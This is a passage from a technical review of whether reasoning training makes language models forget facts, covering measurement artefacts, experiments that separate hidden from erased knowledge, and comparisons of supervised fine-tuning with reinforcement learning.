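But the names of the groups are misleading. "Culture" consists of just two tasks, judging whether a sentence about sport is plausible and picking a film similar to those on a list. "Knowledge" combines two sets of factual questions with an object-counting task and a reading-comprehension test, in which the model answers from a story it has just read. A model could do badly on the counting or reading task without forgetting any facts.

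Most of the factual questions fall into two groups, liberal arts (subjects such as history, law and geography) and science and technology (including medicine and biology). Both groups draw mainly on MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions. Forgetting in these groups was between 2% and 9%, and each of the four models gained more than it lost. With lucky guesses removed, QwQ-32B's accuracy rose from 81.9% to 86.1% in liberal arts and from 69.7% to 85.0% in science and technology.

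Some of that rise comes from how the models were tested. The base models answered MMLU questions directly, after seeing a few examples, while the reasoning models could think first. Thinking helps a model recall facts as well as work through physics calculations, so its benefit could hide a loss of direct recall in these figures.

A smaller experiment hints that training for reasoning can weaken recall while improving calculation. In *PolyGLU* (2026), SFT on mathematical reasoning lowered one experimental model's scores on general benchmarks by an average of 2.9 points. The model lost 8.5 points on SciQ, a set of science questions that mostly test recall, but gained 3.1 on the scientific and mathematical parts of MMLU. The biggest gains there were in quantitative subjects, including 21 points in high-school statistics.

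### Right answers in the wrong form

A benchmark score also depends on whether a program can find the model's answer. Harmon and colleagues read individual responses and found that a model trained on code might answer a question about a US president and then keep writing code, sometimes with more answers inside it. Forgetting looked severe when they tested specialised models with an ordinary chat prompt, but most of this apparent forgetting disappeared when they added a few worked examples to the prompt.

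The code-reasoning models had similar trouble. When the options were numbers, they gave the number instead of the letter beside it, or they put the answer in a Python variable and printed it. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct sometimes produced random text in several languages. The researchers had a second language model read the responses and extract the answers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct then stood out less, but the overall pattern across models and subjects stayed the same. Format failures therefore seem to account for part of the most extreme results and much less of the moderate ones.

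An example in *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) shows how such a failure can reverse a comparison. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct got an algebra problem wrong. OpenThinker2-32B, which was trained from that model, got the problem right but used capital letters against the instructions. OpenThinker2-32B would therefore score higher on a test of algebra but lower on a test of following instructions.

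The clearest case of false forgetting comes from Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, who trained open models to reason in Greek. All 12 of the trained versions they checked scored about 3 points lower than the original on common-sense questions, a drop consistent enough to look like real forgetting. But when they asked 300 of the questions again and requested only the letter of the answer, the trained models scored 1.7 points higher than the original.

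That lead is only about five questions out of 300, so it is safer to treat it as no difference than as an improvement. But the result shows that repeating an experiment isn't enough to rule out a measurement error, because all 12 versions had been tested with the same kind of prompt and had the same problem with it.

Correcting for format doesn't remove every loss in that study. The first Greek version of Qwen that the researchers released scored 75.8% on a larger set of common-sense questions, against 82.4% for the original. Counting only responses with the requested answer line narrowed the gap to 4 points (78.8% against 82.8%). The remaining gap may be a real loss, but it may also reflect which questions each model answered in the right form, or chance variation between training runs. When Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained the same model three times and changed only the random seed, its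 average score was 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. In the run that scored 68.7%, 41% of the responses lacked the requested answer line.

A loss measured in a particular released model is real despite that variation. But one model is poor evidence about a training method, because a second run of the same method might have scored several points better or worse.

In *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning*, Ren, Deng and colleagues (2026) studied how training on mathematics produces this kind of change. They fine-tuned models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with worked solutions, and tracked their responses to MMLU questions, which should be answered with A, B, C or D. Training on each worked solution makes openings such as "To solve this" slightly more likely, and over thousands of examples this gradually shifts probability away from the four letters.

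An ordinary MMLU score can miss a drop in the total probability a model gives to the four answer letters. Suppose a model gives the right letter a probability of 60% and the other three 10% each. After training, it gives the right letter 6% and the others 1% each, and the rest goes to "To solve this" and similar openings. If the scoring program compares only the four letters, the model still gets the question right. But if the model writes its answer freely, it will now usually begin a worked solution. Ren and colleagues therefore tracked the total probability of the four letters as well as accuracy.

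They then tested whether the damage depended on the format. They taught a base model to answer MMLU questions in one format, then trained it on GSM8K in either the same format or a different one. The model got much worse at following the MMLU instructions when the formats matched, but mostly kept following them when the formats differed. It learned the mathematics in both cases. If the training had erased the model's knowledge of the MMLU subjects, changing the format of the mathematics problems should not have helped so much.

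Such changes in behaviour seem common. Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) tested models of up to 80 billion parameters with a framework called CapTrack and found that post-training affects factual knowledge and also causes pronounced changes in robustness and default behaviour. A model that ignores the requested format is less useful, but a developer can fix that without teaching it any facts.

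### What multiple-choice tests can miss

Correcting for lucky guesses and format failures lowers the estimate of forgetting. But multiple-choice tests can also understate forgetting, because they only require a model to recognise the right answer. A model that can't name the designer of Brannsted's clock tower may still pick "Ilse Varnholt" from four options because the name fits better than the others. Calderon and colleagues found that frontier models already store many facts they fail to recall, so a model could easily still recognise facts it can no longer recall.

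Suppose a model recognises 70 of 100 rare answers and can recall 40 of them without help. After training, it still recognises 70 but can recall only 20. Its score on open questions would halve, but on a four-option test it would score about 77% both times, including lucky guesses, and would seem to have forgotten almost nothing.

The distilled Llama may still recognise some facts it can no longer recall. It lost 16 points on TriviaQA, where a model has to produce the answer itself. In Harmon and colleagues' multiple-choice tests, its accuracy in the liberal arts rose from 64.6% to 65.8% after lucky guesses were removed. This contrast doesn't prove the point, because the two studies used different questions and prompts, and a model can sometimes find an exam answer by ruling out the other options. But it shows that a good multiple-choice result isn't grounds for dismissing a loss on open questions.

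Exam questions also cover mostly well-known material. Apart from the mathematics problems, almost all of the benchmarks in Harmon and colleagues' study are multiple-choice, and none is designed to test rare facts. The study is good evidence against a general collapse of knowledge after reasoning training, but weak evidence about rare facts, where the erosion argument predicts the greatest loss.

### A test that would settle the size of the loss

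A better test would put open questions about rare facts to a reasoning model and to the exact checkpoint it was trained from. Guessing would matter much less, since a model that has never encountered Varnholt's name is very unlikely to guess it. The test should also include facts of varying popularity, so that researchers could check whether models lose more rare facts than common ones.

Both models should answer every question with and without thinking. For a base model, that means one prompt with examples of direct answers and another with examples of step-by-step reasoning. The grader should accept the right answer in any form and record refusals and unfinished responses separately from wrong answers. Each model should also answer the whole set several times, because the differences between its own runs show how much apparent forgetting is noise.

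The test wouldn't have to be enormous. Suppose that 10% of the answers change from right to wrong and 10% from wrong to right by chance alone. With 2,000 questions, the standard error of the change in accuracy is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.10+0.10}{2000}} = 0.01$$

or one percentage point, so a real loss of 3 points would usually be visible. To draw conclusions about a training method, researchers would also need to repeat the training with several random seeds.

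If the reasoning model did worse only without thinking, training would have made direct recall harder, but the model could still recall the facts by thinking. If it did worse on rare facts both with and without thinking, users would no longer be able to get some of those facts from the model, although they might still be in its weights.

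## Whether a missing fact has been erased or hidden

Suppose that before reasoning training, a model correctly answered that Ilse Varnholt designed Brannsted's clock tower. After the training, it gives a wrong name whether or not it reasons first. Several tests can help show whether the fact is still in its weights.

### Ways to look for a hidden fact

*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) counts a fact as erased only if the weights would be the same, apart from random variation, had the fact been different. For example, the fact of who designed the tower is erased only if the model would have ended up with the same weights had Karl Lindqvist designed it and the web pages named him. Nobody can run that comparison on a large model, so researchers try to recover the fact instead. If they succeed without supplying the answer, the fact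 must have survived, but a failure may mean either that the fact is gone or that they used the wrong method.

The easiest way to test whether a fact is hidden is to change the prompt. Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan argued in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference* (2024) that a model infers from the prompt which task to do, and that fine-tuning biases this inference towards the tasks in the latest training data. A model recently trained on mathematics might treat a trivia question as a problem to solve. They found that lost abilities came back when the prompts looked less like the fine-tuning data. The encyclopedia openings that Calderon and colleagues used also change the prompt. A right answer to a new prompt may still be a guess, as with repeated sampling.

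Probes look for a fact in the model's activations, so the model doesn't have to answer. *LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested the OLMo 2 models, whose training data are public, with multiple-choice questions about people and things that appear only once in those data. The probes scored 84%, while the models' own answers scored 54%. The gap is probably smaller than it looks, because the probes have a higher baseline. On questions about events after the models' training, they scored 51–64% and the answers 33–44%.

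Ye and colleagues also label a fact "Weight-level Erasure" if it was in the training data but the model answers wrongly and its internal signals are weak. This label is too strong, because a fact that appeared only once in the data may never have entered the weights, and a probe can miss a fact that did. Deeb and Roger describe models in which probes found little but other prompts could still elicit the information.

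Brief retraining is a more powerful test. Researchers train the model on some of the old questions and test it on the rest. If the two sets of facts are unrelated, the retraining can't teach the held-out answers, so any that return must have been in the weights already.

Researchers can also test whether missing facts are hidden by undoing part of the weight change and checking whether the model recalls them again. The part they undo has to be too small to contain the individual facts, since undoing the whole change would recreate the original model and bring back even erased facts. Undoing a random part of the same size should not restore the facts.

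*Fine Until Fine-Tuned* (Sheikh, 2026) shows that a failed test can be misleading. A 9-billion-parameter model trained about eight times on each of 579 worked solutions solved 95.4% of a set of held-out mathematics problems. After twenty harsh updates on ordinary instructions, it solved only 59.3%. Adding "Wait" whenever it stopped early recovered 41% of the loss, measured against a model trained once on each of many more solutions. This recovery was small enough to meet the criterion Sheikh had set in advance for a real loss of ability.

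But five updates of reasoning training on new problems closed 98% of the gap. Twenty updates on chat responses with almost no mathematics in them worked equally well, so the extra training can't have worked by teaching mathematics again. Full recovery was possible in principle, since the training changed only small add-on matrices and left the original weights unchanged.

### From nearly 100% to 10% in 150 updates

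Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, applied the retraining test to facts. They wrote biographies of invented people, each giving a birthday, birth city, university, major, employer and employer's city. They trained a new model on 100,000 of these biographies, taught it to answer questions about them, and then trained it on 20,000 new people.

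Within 150 updates on the new people, accuracy on the old ones fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. The researchers then took copies of the model from various points in training, trained each copy for one pass on half of the old questions, and tested it on the other half. Accuracy was close to 100% for copies from the first 150 updates, and still 96% for a copy from the end of training.

Nobody can work out one invented person's birthday from another's, so the model must still have stored the answers. The researchers called this spurious forgetting. But the retraining used half of the questions about 100,000 people, so the experiment doesn't show that a small amount of retraining would have been enough to bring the answers back.

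Their explanation is that answering a question requires both knowledge of the fact and what they call task alignment, the ability to apply stored knowledge to that kind of question. The first training updates on facts about new people undo this alignment, especially in the network's lowest layers. When they kept those layers fixed, accuracy on old tasks after later training rose from 11% to 44%, compared with 22% for the best other remedy they tried.

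### How new facts push old ones out of reach

*When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) shows in more detail how training on new facts can hide old ones. The researchers trained a small language model on two groups of invented people, A and B. They split the possible answers for each attribute, such as hometown, into two lists, then gave everyone in group A answers from the first list and everyone in group B answers from the second. They then trained the model only on new people whose answers all came from the second list.

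Recall of group A collapsed to 12%, then partly recovered, although no one from group A appeared in training again, and then began a slow decline. Recall of group B barely fell during the collapse. When the new people had answers from both lists, recall of both groups fell slowly and steadily, without a collapse.

To explain this, the team built a much simpler model that stores each fact as a key and a value. The key represents the question, and the value is the answer. The key for fact *i* is

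$$k_i = \sqrt{\alpha}\,\mu + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,e_i$$

Every key contains the same vector $\mu$ and its own random part $e_i$. The number $\alpha$ sets how much the keys share. In a language model, the shared part might come from wording common to questions such as "Where was she born?"

The simple model multiplies the key by a weight matrix to get a hidden state. It then rescales the hidden state to a fixed length (normalization) and uses a second matrix to score the possible answers.

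Training on a new fact changes the first matrix to correct the error on that fact. But any two keys overlap by about $\alpha$, so the same change moves the hidden state of every other fact. If $\bar\delta$ is the average error on the new facts, the hidden state $h_a$ of an old fact moves at a rate of roughly

$$\dot h_a \approx -\alpha\,\bar\delta$$

The individual errors mostly cancel in the average, which leaves what the new facts have in common. Here, that is mainly the second list of answers, so training shifts the model's answers about every old fact towards that list. For example, if a person in group A comes from Boston, the model now scores cities on the second list higher than Boston.

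But Boston may still have the highest score on its own list. In the simple model, recall of group A fell to 17% at its lowest, but the right answer still ranked first on its own list for 93% of the facts.

The common push also acts much faster than the model learns individual facts. With 128 new facts and $\alpha$ = 0.5, the average error affects every hidden state with a weight of 0.5, while a new fact's own error affects its hidden state with a weight of 1/128, or about 0.008. The model therefore learns which list the new answers come from long before it learns the answers.

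### Why the old facts come back, and why some recall is lost for good

Normalization reverses the push. Suppose the common shift has length *s* and the part of a hidden state that is specific to its fact has length $\sigma$. After rescaling, the specific part makes up

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{s^2+\sigma^2}}$$

of the total length. If $\sigma$ = 1, a shift that grows from 0 to 1 cuts this from 1 to about 0.71.

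At first, this helps the model with the new facts, because their specific parts still point to wrong answers. Once the model has learned those facts, the specific parts point to the right answers and the shift gets in the way, so further training reduces it. Palit and colleagues show that the shift grows when

$$\sigma\,\gamma_{\text{shared}} - s\,\gamma_{\text{specific}}$$

is positive and shrinks when it is negative. The two $\gamma$ terms measure how strongly the shared direction and the specific parts favour the right answers to the new questions. The shared direction can pick the right list but not the right city, so its term soon falls to about zero. The specific term starts out negative and turns positive as the model learns. Since the old facts moved along with the new ones, they move back with them too. Without normalization, recall of group A never recovered.

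Other changes are never reversed, and they add up. The random parts of the keys also overlap slightly, so each new fact separately shifts each old one by a small amount. When the simple model got a fact from group A wrong, it was twice as likely to give the answer of the most similar new fact as the answer of a random one.

Rehearsal prevents much of the collapse but little of this erosion. Mixing 16 of the 128 old facts into the training raised the lowest recall of the other 112 from 17% to 50%, but raised their final recall only from 54% to 62%.

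The small language model behaved much the same way. Subtracting the average change from its answer scores removed the collapse and left only the slow decline.

### Removing one direction from a real model

An existing language model doesn't have neatly separated lists of answers, so Palit and colleagues ran a further test on OLMo 2 1B, which has about a billion parameters. They tracked 422 facts, such as companies' headquarters and people's citizenship, of which the model got 87% right. They then trained it on two sets of new facts, whose answers never began with the same token as an old answer. One set described invented people with random employers, cities, nationalities and languages. The other named the makers of real products that the model didn't know.

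The team examined how training had changed each of 112 weight matrices. They used singular value decomposition, a standard technique, to split each change into simple components ranked by size. The largest component accounted for about 15% of the change, measured by squared size, and the team removed it from each matrix. The table shows the percentage of facts the model recalled with and without this component.

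| New facts | Updates | Old facts, as trained | Old facts, component removed | New facts, as trained | New facts, component removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28 | 77 | 3 | 1 |
| | 400 | 38 | 70 | 90 | 40 |
| Real products | 80 | 73 | 88 | 46 | 25 |
| | 400 | 55 | 79 | 100 | 66 |

Removing a random component of the same size made no difference. A single component in each matrix is also unlikely to store hundreds of unrelated facts, so most of the old facts must have survived in the rest of the weights.

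With real products, recall of the old facts fell by 32 points over 400 updates, and the edit restored 24 of those points. About three quarters of the loss therefore came from facts that the model still stored but could not access. The rest may have come from erosion of the stored facts, or the edit may have missed part of the shift.

The edit also removed some of the new facts the model had learned, which could explain part of the improvement. But the edited model's recall of the old facts was still 7 to 15 points higher than that of earlier versions that knew as many of the new products.

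Recall of the old facts recovered less during ordinary training. It rose only from 28% to 38% with the invented people and never recovered with the real products. The researchers suggest that a product's type is a clue to its maker, since a car's maker is probably a car company. The common shift would therefore keep helping with the new facts, so training would never reverse it. This explanation is plausible but not established, because the two sets differ in other ways and the team tested only one existing model.

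### Fast suppression and slow loss

Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, found a similar split in models that learned languages and grammars. They trained a small model on English and French, then on English alone. The model stopped writing French well before 100 updates, but its activations still differed between coherent French and shuffled words until after about 100 updates. It recovered immediately if the researchers added French back to the training before that point, but relearned the language much less easily afterward.

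In an artificial grammar, the team varied the learning rate $\eta$, which sets the size of each update. If every update moves a weight in the same direction, the weight moves by about $\eta t$ after *t* updates. If the directions are random, the updates partly cancel, and it moves by only about $\eta\sqrt{t}$. The number of updates needed to move a distance *d* is therefore

$$t_{\text{same direction}} \approx \frac{d}{\eta} \qquad t_{\text{random}} \approx \left(\frac{d}{\eta}\right)^2$$

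If the learning rate is cut to a third, a consistent push on the weights should take three times as long to have the same effect, and random drift should take nine times as long. In the experiments, the model's old behaviour disappeared at the speed expected from a consistent push, while its internal representations deteriorated at the speed expected from random drift. A penalty for moving away from the starting weights could prevent the deterioration.

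Random drift differs somewhat from the erosion that Palit and colleagues describe, which comes from interference by particular new facts. But both grow with further training, so a fact that is only hidden after a short run may be erased after a longer one.

Rare facts are probably the most vulnerable. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) found that when models learned new facts, they were more likely to lose facts they had only partly known than facts they had known well. It argues that weakly encoded facts are already hard to recall, so even moderate drift can make them inaccessible. A shift shared across facts should also make models get these facts wrong first, because a smaller change is enough to make another answer more likely than the right one. This is another reason not to treat heavier losses among rare facts as proof of erasure.

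### Later facts in place of earlier ones

O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, taught a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model twenty invented facts, one after another. One was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. When they taught each fact by repeating a single statement, the model ended up answering 1% of questions about the first nineteen facts correctly. When they used 24 varied examples for each fact, it answered 46% correctly.

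How well the model recalled a fact depended on how it learned later ones. In a separate experiment, the model learned one fact and then ten more. When it learned the ten by repetition, it answered 8–9% of questions about the first fact correctly. When it learned them from varied examples, it answered 44–48% correctly. How it had learned the first fact made no clear difference. However, repetition also changed the weights more, so the benefit of variety may come partly from smaller updates.

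After training by repetition, the model got every question about an earlier fact wrong in 54 cases. The log-probability it assigned to a sentence stating the fact had risen when it was taught the fact, and a median of 69% of that rise remained. Of the 327 wrong answers in these cases, 225 contained material from a fact the model had learned later. This looks like interference, with newer facts displacing older ones in the answers.

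O'Neill and colleagues call this indirect evidence that the facts survived. They didn't recover the forgotten answers, and a model can assign a sentence a higher probability without being able to use the fact it states. Some of the remaining rise in probability may also come from the style that the invented statements share. Even with varied examples, the sequence of updates also lowered the average score on a mixed test of mathematics, general knowledge and following instructions from 81.0% to 62.3%.

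### What this suggests about reasoning models

These experiments mostly trained models on new facts or on a narrower range of text. Reasoning traces contain relatively few facts about the world, so training on them probably causes less direct competition between old and new answers.

A shift shared across factual questions could still occur, because language models use normalization, the questions share much of their wording, and reasoning traces push responses towards the same few openings, as Ren and colleagues saw with worked mathematics solutions. The shift might also be permanent. Training would have little tendency to reverse it, because a step-by-step style keeps helping on every new mathematics problem, much as the type of product kept helping OLMo predict the maker.

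This could explain why DeepMath-Zero lost 20 points on TriviaQA although its weights barely changed. A small change in one direction can hide many facts at once, while damaging thousands of them separately would presumably take a larger change. This explanation is only a conjecture, and part of the loss came from answers that kept repeating themselves.

The most direct evidence from reasoning training is a 2025 interpretability study, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Robustness in Finetuned Reasoning Models*. It examined supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on chains of thought, which improved reasoning but severely reduced general performance. The researchers used a crosscoder, which describes the activations of two models with a single set of features, or recurring patterns. They found that SFT repurposed features found in both models for reasoning and suppressed features found only in the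 base model.

They then blocked the training signal to each group of features separately. The model still learned to reason when the base-only features could not change, but not when the shared features were fixed. The suppression was therefore an avoidable side effect, at least in this experiment.

However, a feature can be suppressed without a fact being lost. General performance covers much more than recall, and a suppressed feature might become active again with another prompt. A crosscoder is also an approximation, so a feature that seems to exist only in the base model may survive in the reasoning model in a slightly different form.

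*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Mechanisms in Base Models* examines R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the distilled model that lost 16 points on TriviaQA. Like other reasoning models, it often backtracks, meaning it stops and reconsiders a step. The researchers found a direction in the original Llama's activations that triggers backtracking when they add it to the distilled model. Distillation apparently connected something already in the model to a new habit. This is consistent with the idea that reasoning training redirects existing mechanisms more than it replaces them, but it doesn't show what happened to the missing facts.

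*Spectral Rewiring for Exploration, Purification, and Model Merging* (2026) extracted a compact part of the weight change from reasoning training that preserved all of the improvement in mathematics. If a model with only that part of the change also recalled more facts than the full reasoning model, the discarded part must have been hiding those additional facts.

The merging experiments by Harmon and colleagues seem to be the closest anyone has come to such a test, and they did not reliably reduce forgetting. But merging scales down the whole weight change evenly, so it can weaken the reasoning without fully removing the part of that change that hides facts. Its failure is therefore only weak evidence that the facts were erased.

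No one seems to have tried to recover lost facts by retraining a released reasoning model. Sheikh recovered reasoning, rather than facts, that a model had lost in later training. The distilled Llama would be a good candidate because the original Llama is public. Researchers could collect the TriviaQA questions that the original answered correctly and the distilled model did not, briefly retrain the distilled model on half of them, and test it on the other half. They would also need to give the same retraining to a model that had never learned these facts, since practice at trivia can improve a model's guesses.

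## Whether the training method decides what is lost

If training can hide facts by shifting a model's answers to many questions at once, a method that shifts the model less should hide fewer facts. Several research groups argue that on-policy reinforcement learning is such a method and mostly preserves old knowledge, whereas supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on another model's text disturbs it.

The twelve pairs of models don't obviously fit this claim, since two of the three models trained with RLVR alone lost more on TriviaQA than any of the distilled ones. But the pairs also differed in their data, size and starting point. Controlled experiments allow a fairer comparison, although most measured skills such as following instructions, and only a few measured factual knowledge.

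### Why imitation might do more damage

SFT raises the probability of every token in the teacher's text, including tokens the model would almost never write. If the model gives a token a probability of *p*, the push on that token's score is proportional to 1 − *p*, so a token with a probability of 1% gets about ten times the push of one with a probability of 90%. Text in an unfamiliar style therefore changes the model most. Reinforcement learning uses the same calculation, scaled by the weight of each attempt, but the model wrote the tokens itself, so most of them already had a high probability.

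Researchers measure how far training has moved a model's answers with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi) = \sum_y \pi_0(y)\,\ln\frac{\pi_0(y)}{\pi(y)}$$

Here $\pi_0(y)$ is the probability of response *y* before training and $\pi(y)$ is its probability afterwards. Suppose a model has to name a prime number between 12 and 18. Both 13 and 17 are right, and the model answers 13 in 90% of its attempts and 17 in the other 10%. Reinforcement learning rewards both answers equally, so it has no reason to change anything, and the divergence stays at zero. If a teacher always writes 17, SFT pulls the model towards 17. Once the model answers 17 in 90% of its attempts, the divergence is

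$$0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.1} + 0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.9} \approx 1.76$$

The model is right every time in both cases, but SFT has moved it a long way for no gain in accuracy.

There is also an argument for the opposite prediction. Both training objectives can be written as a KL divergence between the model and an ideal target. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that SFT draws its samples from the target, while reinforcement learning draws them from the model. SFT therefore penalises the model for leaving out anything in the target, which should keep the model's probability spread widely. With reinforcement learning, the model can settle on one kind of answer and drop the rest.

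*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) compared the two arguments in a simple simulation that represented old knowledge and a new task as two peaks in a probability distribution. When the model had a single peak that had to move, SFT lost slightly less of its overlap with the old peak than reinforcement learning did (0.64 against 0.70). When the model had two peaks, reinforcement learning moved one to the new task and left the other almost untouched, while SFT lost 0.12 of the overlap. Chen and colleagues argue that language models, which can do many different things, are more like the two-peak model. But even there, reinforcement learning began to cause forgetting when the new task's peak was further away.

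### Learning the same task both ways

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools. They trained dozens of versions with different settings so that they could compare reinforcement learning and SFT at the same level of success on the new task. Reinforcement learning left the average score on six older tests almost unchanged, while SFT lowered it. The drop was steepest when the new task was mathematics, where even small gains came with large losses on the older tests.

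Chen and colleagues ran a similar comparison on four Llama and Qwen models. They trained the models to follow instructions, to answer MMLU's exam questions, or to play Countdown, where the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For SFT, the models imitated correct responses from a 70-billion-parameter Llama. The table gives the two larger models' changes, in percentage points, on the task they were trained on and their average change across five other tasks.

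| Model | Trained on | SFT: task | SFT: others | GRPO: task | GRPO: others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Instructions | +25.2 | −27.8 | +18.4 | −3.4 |
| | MMLU | +11.1 | −38.5 | +14.6 | +0.2 |
| | Countdown | +25.5 | −36.4 | +60.4 | +0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Instructions | +24.2 | −5.6 | +17.0 | −0.2 |
| | MMLU | +9.4 | −14.6 | +8.4 | −0.2 |
| | Countdown | +10.4 | −29.2 | +29.2 | +0.3 |

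The difference is large and consistent, but it is weak evidence about factual knowledge, because MMLU is at most one of the five other tasks, which include mathematics, instructions and two safety tests. Some of the losses are clearly failures of behaviour. On AlpacaEval, a test in which a judge compares chat replies with GPT-4's, the Llama model won 41.6% of comparisons before training and none after SFT on Countdown. A model that had only forgotten some facts would still win sometimes, so this one had presumably stopped writing ordinary chat replies.

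### Whose text, and how recent

Of the several differences between reinforcement learning and SFT, the one that seems to affect forgetting is that reinforcement learning trains on on-policy text, meaning the model's own latest attempts. Shenfeld and colleagues tested four methods on the chemistry questions. Two trained on on-policy text and two on outside text. In each pair, one method used only correct answers and the other also learned from wrong ones. Both on-policy methods preserved old abilities better, and learning from wrong answers made little difference.

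Chen and colleagues ruled out two other explanations. Removing the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model hardly changed the results, except when Llama models learned to follow instructions. Models trained with REINFORCE, an older algorithm that doesn't compare each attempt with the group average, learned less than those trained with GRPO but forgot similarly little.

To limit forgetting, the training text has to be recent as well as the model's own. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that a model's answers, with the wrong ones removed, are as close to the original model as always-correct answers can be, so SFT on them should change the model very little. But when Chen and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on its own correct answers to MMLU questions, it lost 14.0 points on other tasks, more than the 11.9 it lost by imitating the large Llama. It probably learned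 those particular texts too well, because it trained twice on the same answers, at most five per question. When the researchers collected new answers before each pass through the questions, most of the forgetting disappeared.

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) found in *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Preserves Prior Knowledge Better* that training on text the model didn't write can cause fairly little forgetting if the text resembles what the model might have written. They trained two Qwen vision-language models to solve nine-piece jigsaw puzzles, which neither could do at all beforehand. The table shows results for the larger model, which has 7 billion parameters. RefCOCO tests whether a model can locate an object from a description, and MMMU consists of college-level questions with images.

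| Training | Steps | Puzzles solved (%) | RefCOCO | MMMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 | 90.0 | 51.3 |
| GRPO | 27,360 | 75 | 89.4 | 50.0 |
| SFT on bare answers | 400 | 80 | 32.9 | 22.4 |
| SFT on GPT-4o's reasoning | 4,100 | 78 | 52.5 | 46.1 |
| SFT on correct attempts from the GRPO run | 3,000 | 81 | 81.4 | 48.8 |

SFT on the attempts from the GRPO run taught the puzzles in about a ninth as many steps as GRPO itself, and it preserved old abilities much better than SFT on GPT-4o's reasoning. The training text therefore matters more than the training method. On MMMU, the closest test of knowledge in the table, models trained on the two kinds of reasoning text scored less than three points apart. The collapse after SFT on bare answers can't be a loss of knowledge alone, because that model also scored 0.0 on MMStar, a multiple-choice test on which random guessing would do better.

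These results are relevant to distillation because DeepSeek's distilled models learned from traces that the small models would rarely have written themselves. Training on traces from the small models' own reinforcement learning might have done less damage, but the resulting models would also have been worse at mathematics.

### How well distance predicts forgetting

Shenfeld and colleagues argue that forgetting depends on the KL divergence from the starting model, measured on the new task, whichever training method is used. They first tested this on a small image classifier trained to tell whether a handwritten digit was odd or even. Any even digit counted as a correct answer for an image of an even digit, so the model could do the task in many equally accurate ways. They then checked how well it still recognised pictures of clothes.

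The divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. Changes in the weights explained only 34–58%, depending on the measure, which fits DeepMath-Zero's large loss after a tiny change in its weights. In the small classifier, the team could also work out which correct answers were closest to the starting model. SFT on those answers caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, which is good evidence that distance from the starting model matters more than the algorithm.

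The link between divergence and forgetting is weaker in language models. Divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting in Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments, but Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52, which is equivalent to about 27%. Their 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model lost 14.0 points with a divergence of 3.0 when it trained on its own MMLU answers, but only 0.9 points with a divergence of 34.9 when it learned Countdown by reinforcement learning. Comparing divergences between different tasks is rough, but a law that predicts forgetting from divergence shouldn't be this inaccurate. Shenfeld and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't explain how a shift on the new task disrupts old knowledge.

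### Training on mathematics, testing on facts

Reasoning training mostly uses mathematics and code, so the most relevant experiments use the same problems for both imitation and reinforcement learning. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained two versions of Qwen3-14B-Base this way. One imitated reasoning traces from Qwen3-32B that reached the right answer, and the other learned from the answers alone by GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. These are some of their scores, as percentages.

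| Test | Base | SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, average of four tests | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| HeadQA (healthcare exams) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| CoQA (questions about a supplied text) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
| HaluEval (spotting false statements) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

Huan and colleagues also compared more than 20 released models and found the same pattern. Those trained with reinforcement learning usually improved at other tasks as well as mathematics, while those trained with SFT often got worse at tasks that need little reasoning.

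But missing facts don't explain the biggest losses in the table. CoQA supplies the text that contains the answer, so a score of 1.7% must mean that the model failed to read the text properly or to answer in the expected form. The SFT model's HaluEval score, like those of the distilled models that Li and Ng tested, is too far below chance to be explained by missing facts. The SFT model lost only 2.8 points on HeadQA, the test that depends most on stored facts. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* also reports a large loss on a test that supplies the text, SQuAD 2.0, where the average score of eight models fell from 86.1% to 62.5% after fine-tuning on code.

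Huan and colleagues attribute the difference between the methods to how much each one changed the model's internal activations. Their figures for non-reasoning tasks don't support this very well. The average shift was almost the same for the SFT model in the table (38.2) and the GRPO model (36.9), but the SFT model's average score was 21.1% and the GRPO model's was 53.2%.

Rajani, Gema and colleagues (2025) provide the clearest comparison of facts with skills in *Scalpel vs. Hammer*. They trained OLMo-2-7B-Instruct on school-level mathematics problems, either with GRPO or by SFT on DeepSeek-R1's solutions to the same problems.

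| Test | Original | GRPO | SFT, 1 epoch | SFT, 3 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition problems) | 35 | 40 | 32 | 42 |
| GSM8K (school problems) | 80 | 78 | 73 | 56 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 62 | 59 | 57 | 58 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 68 | 47 | 22 | 33 |

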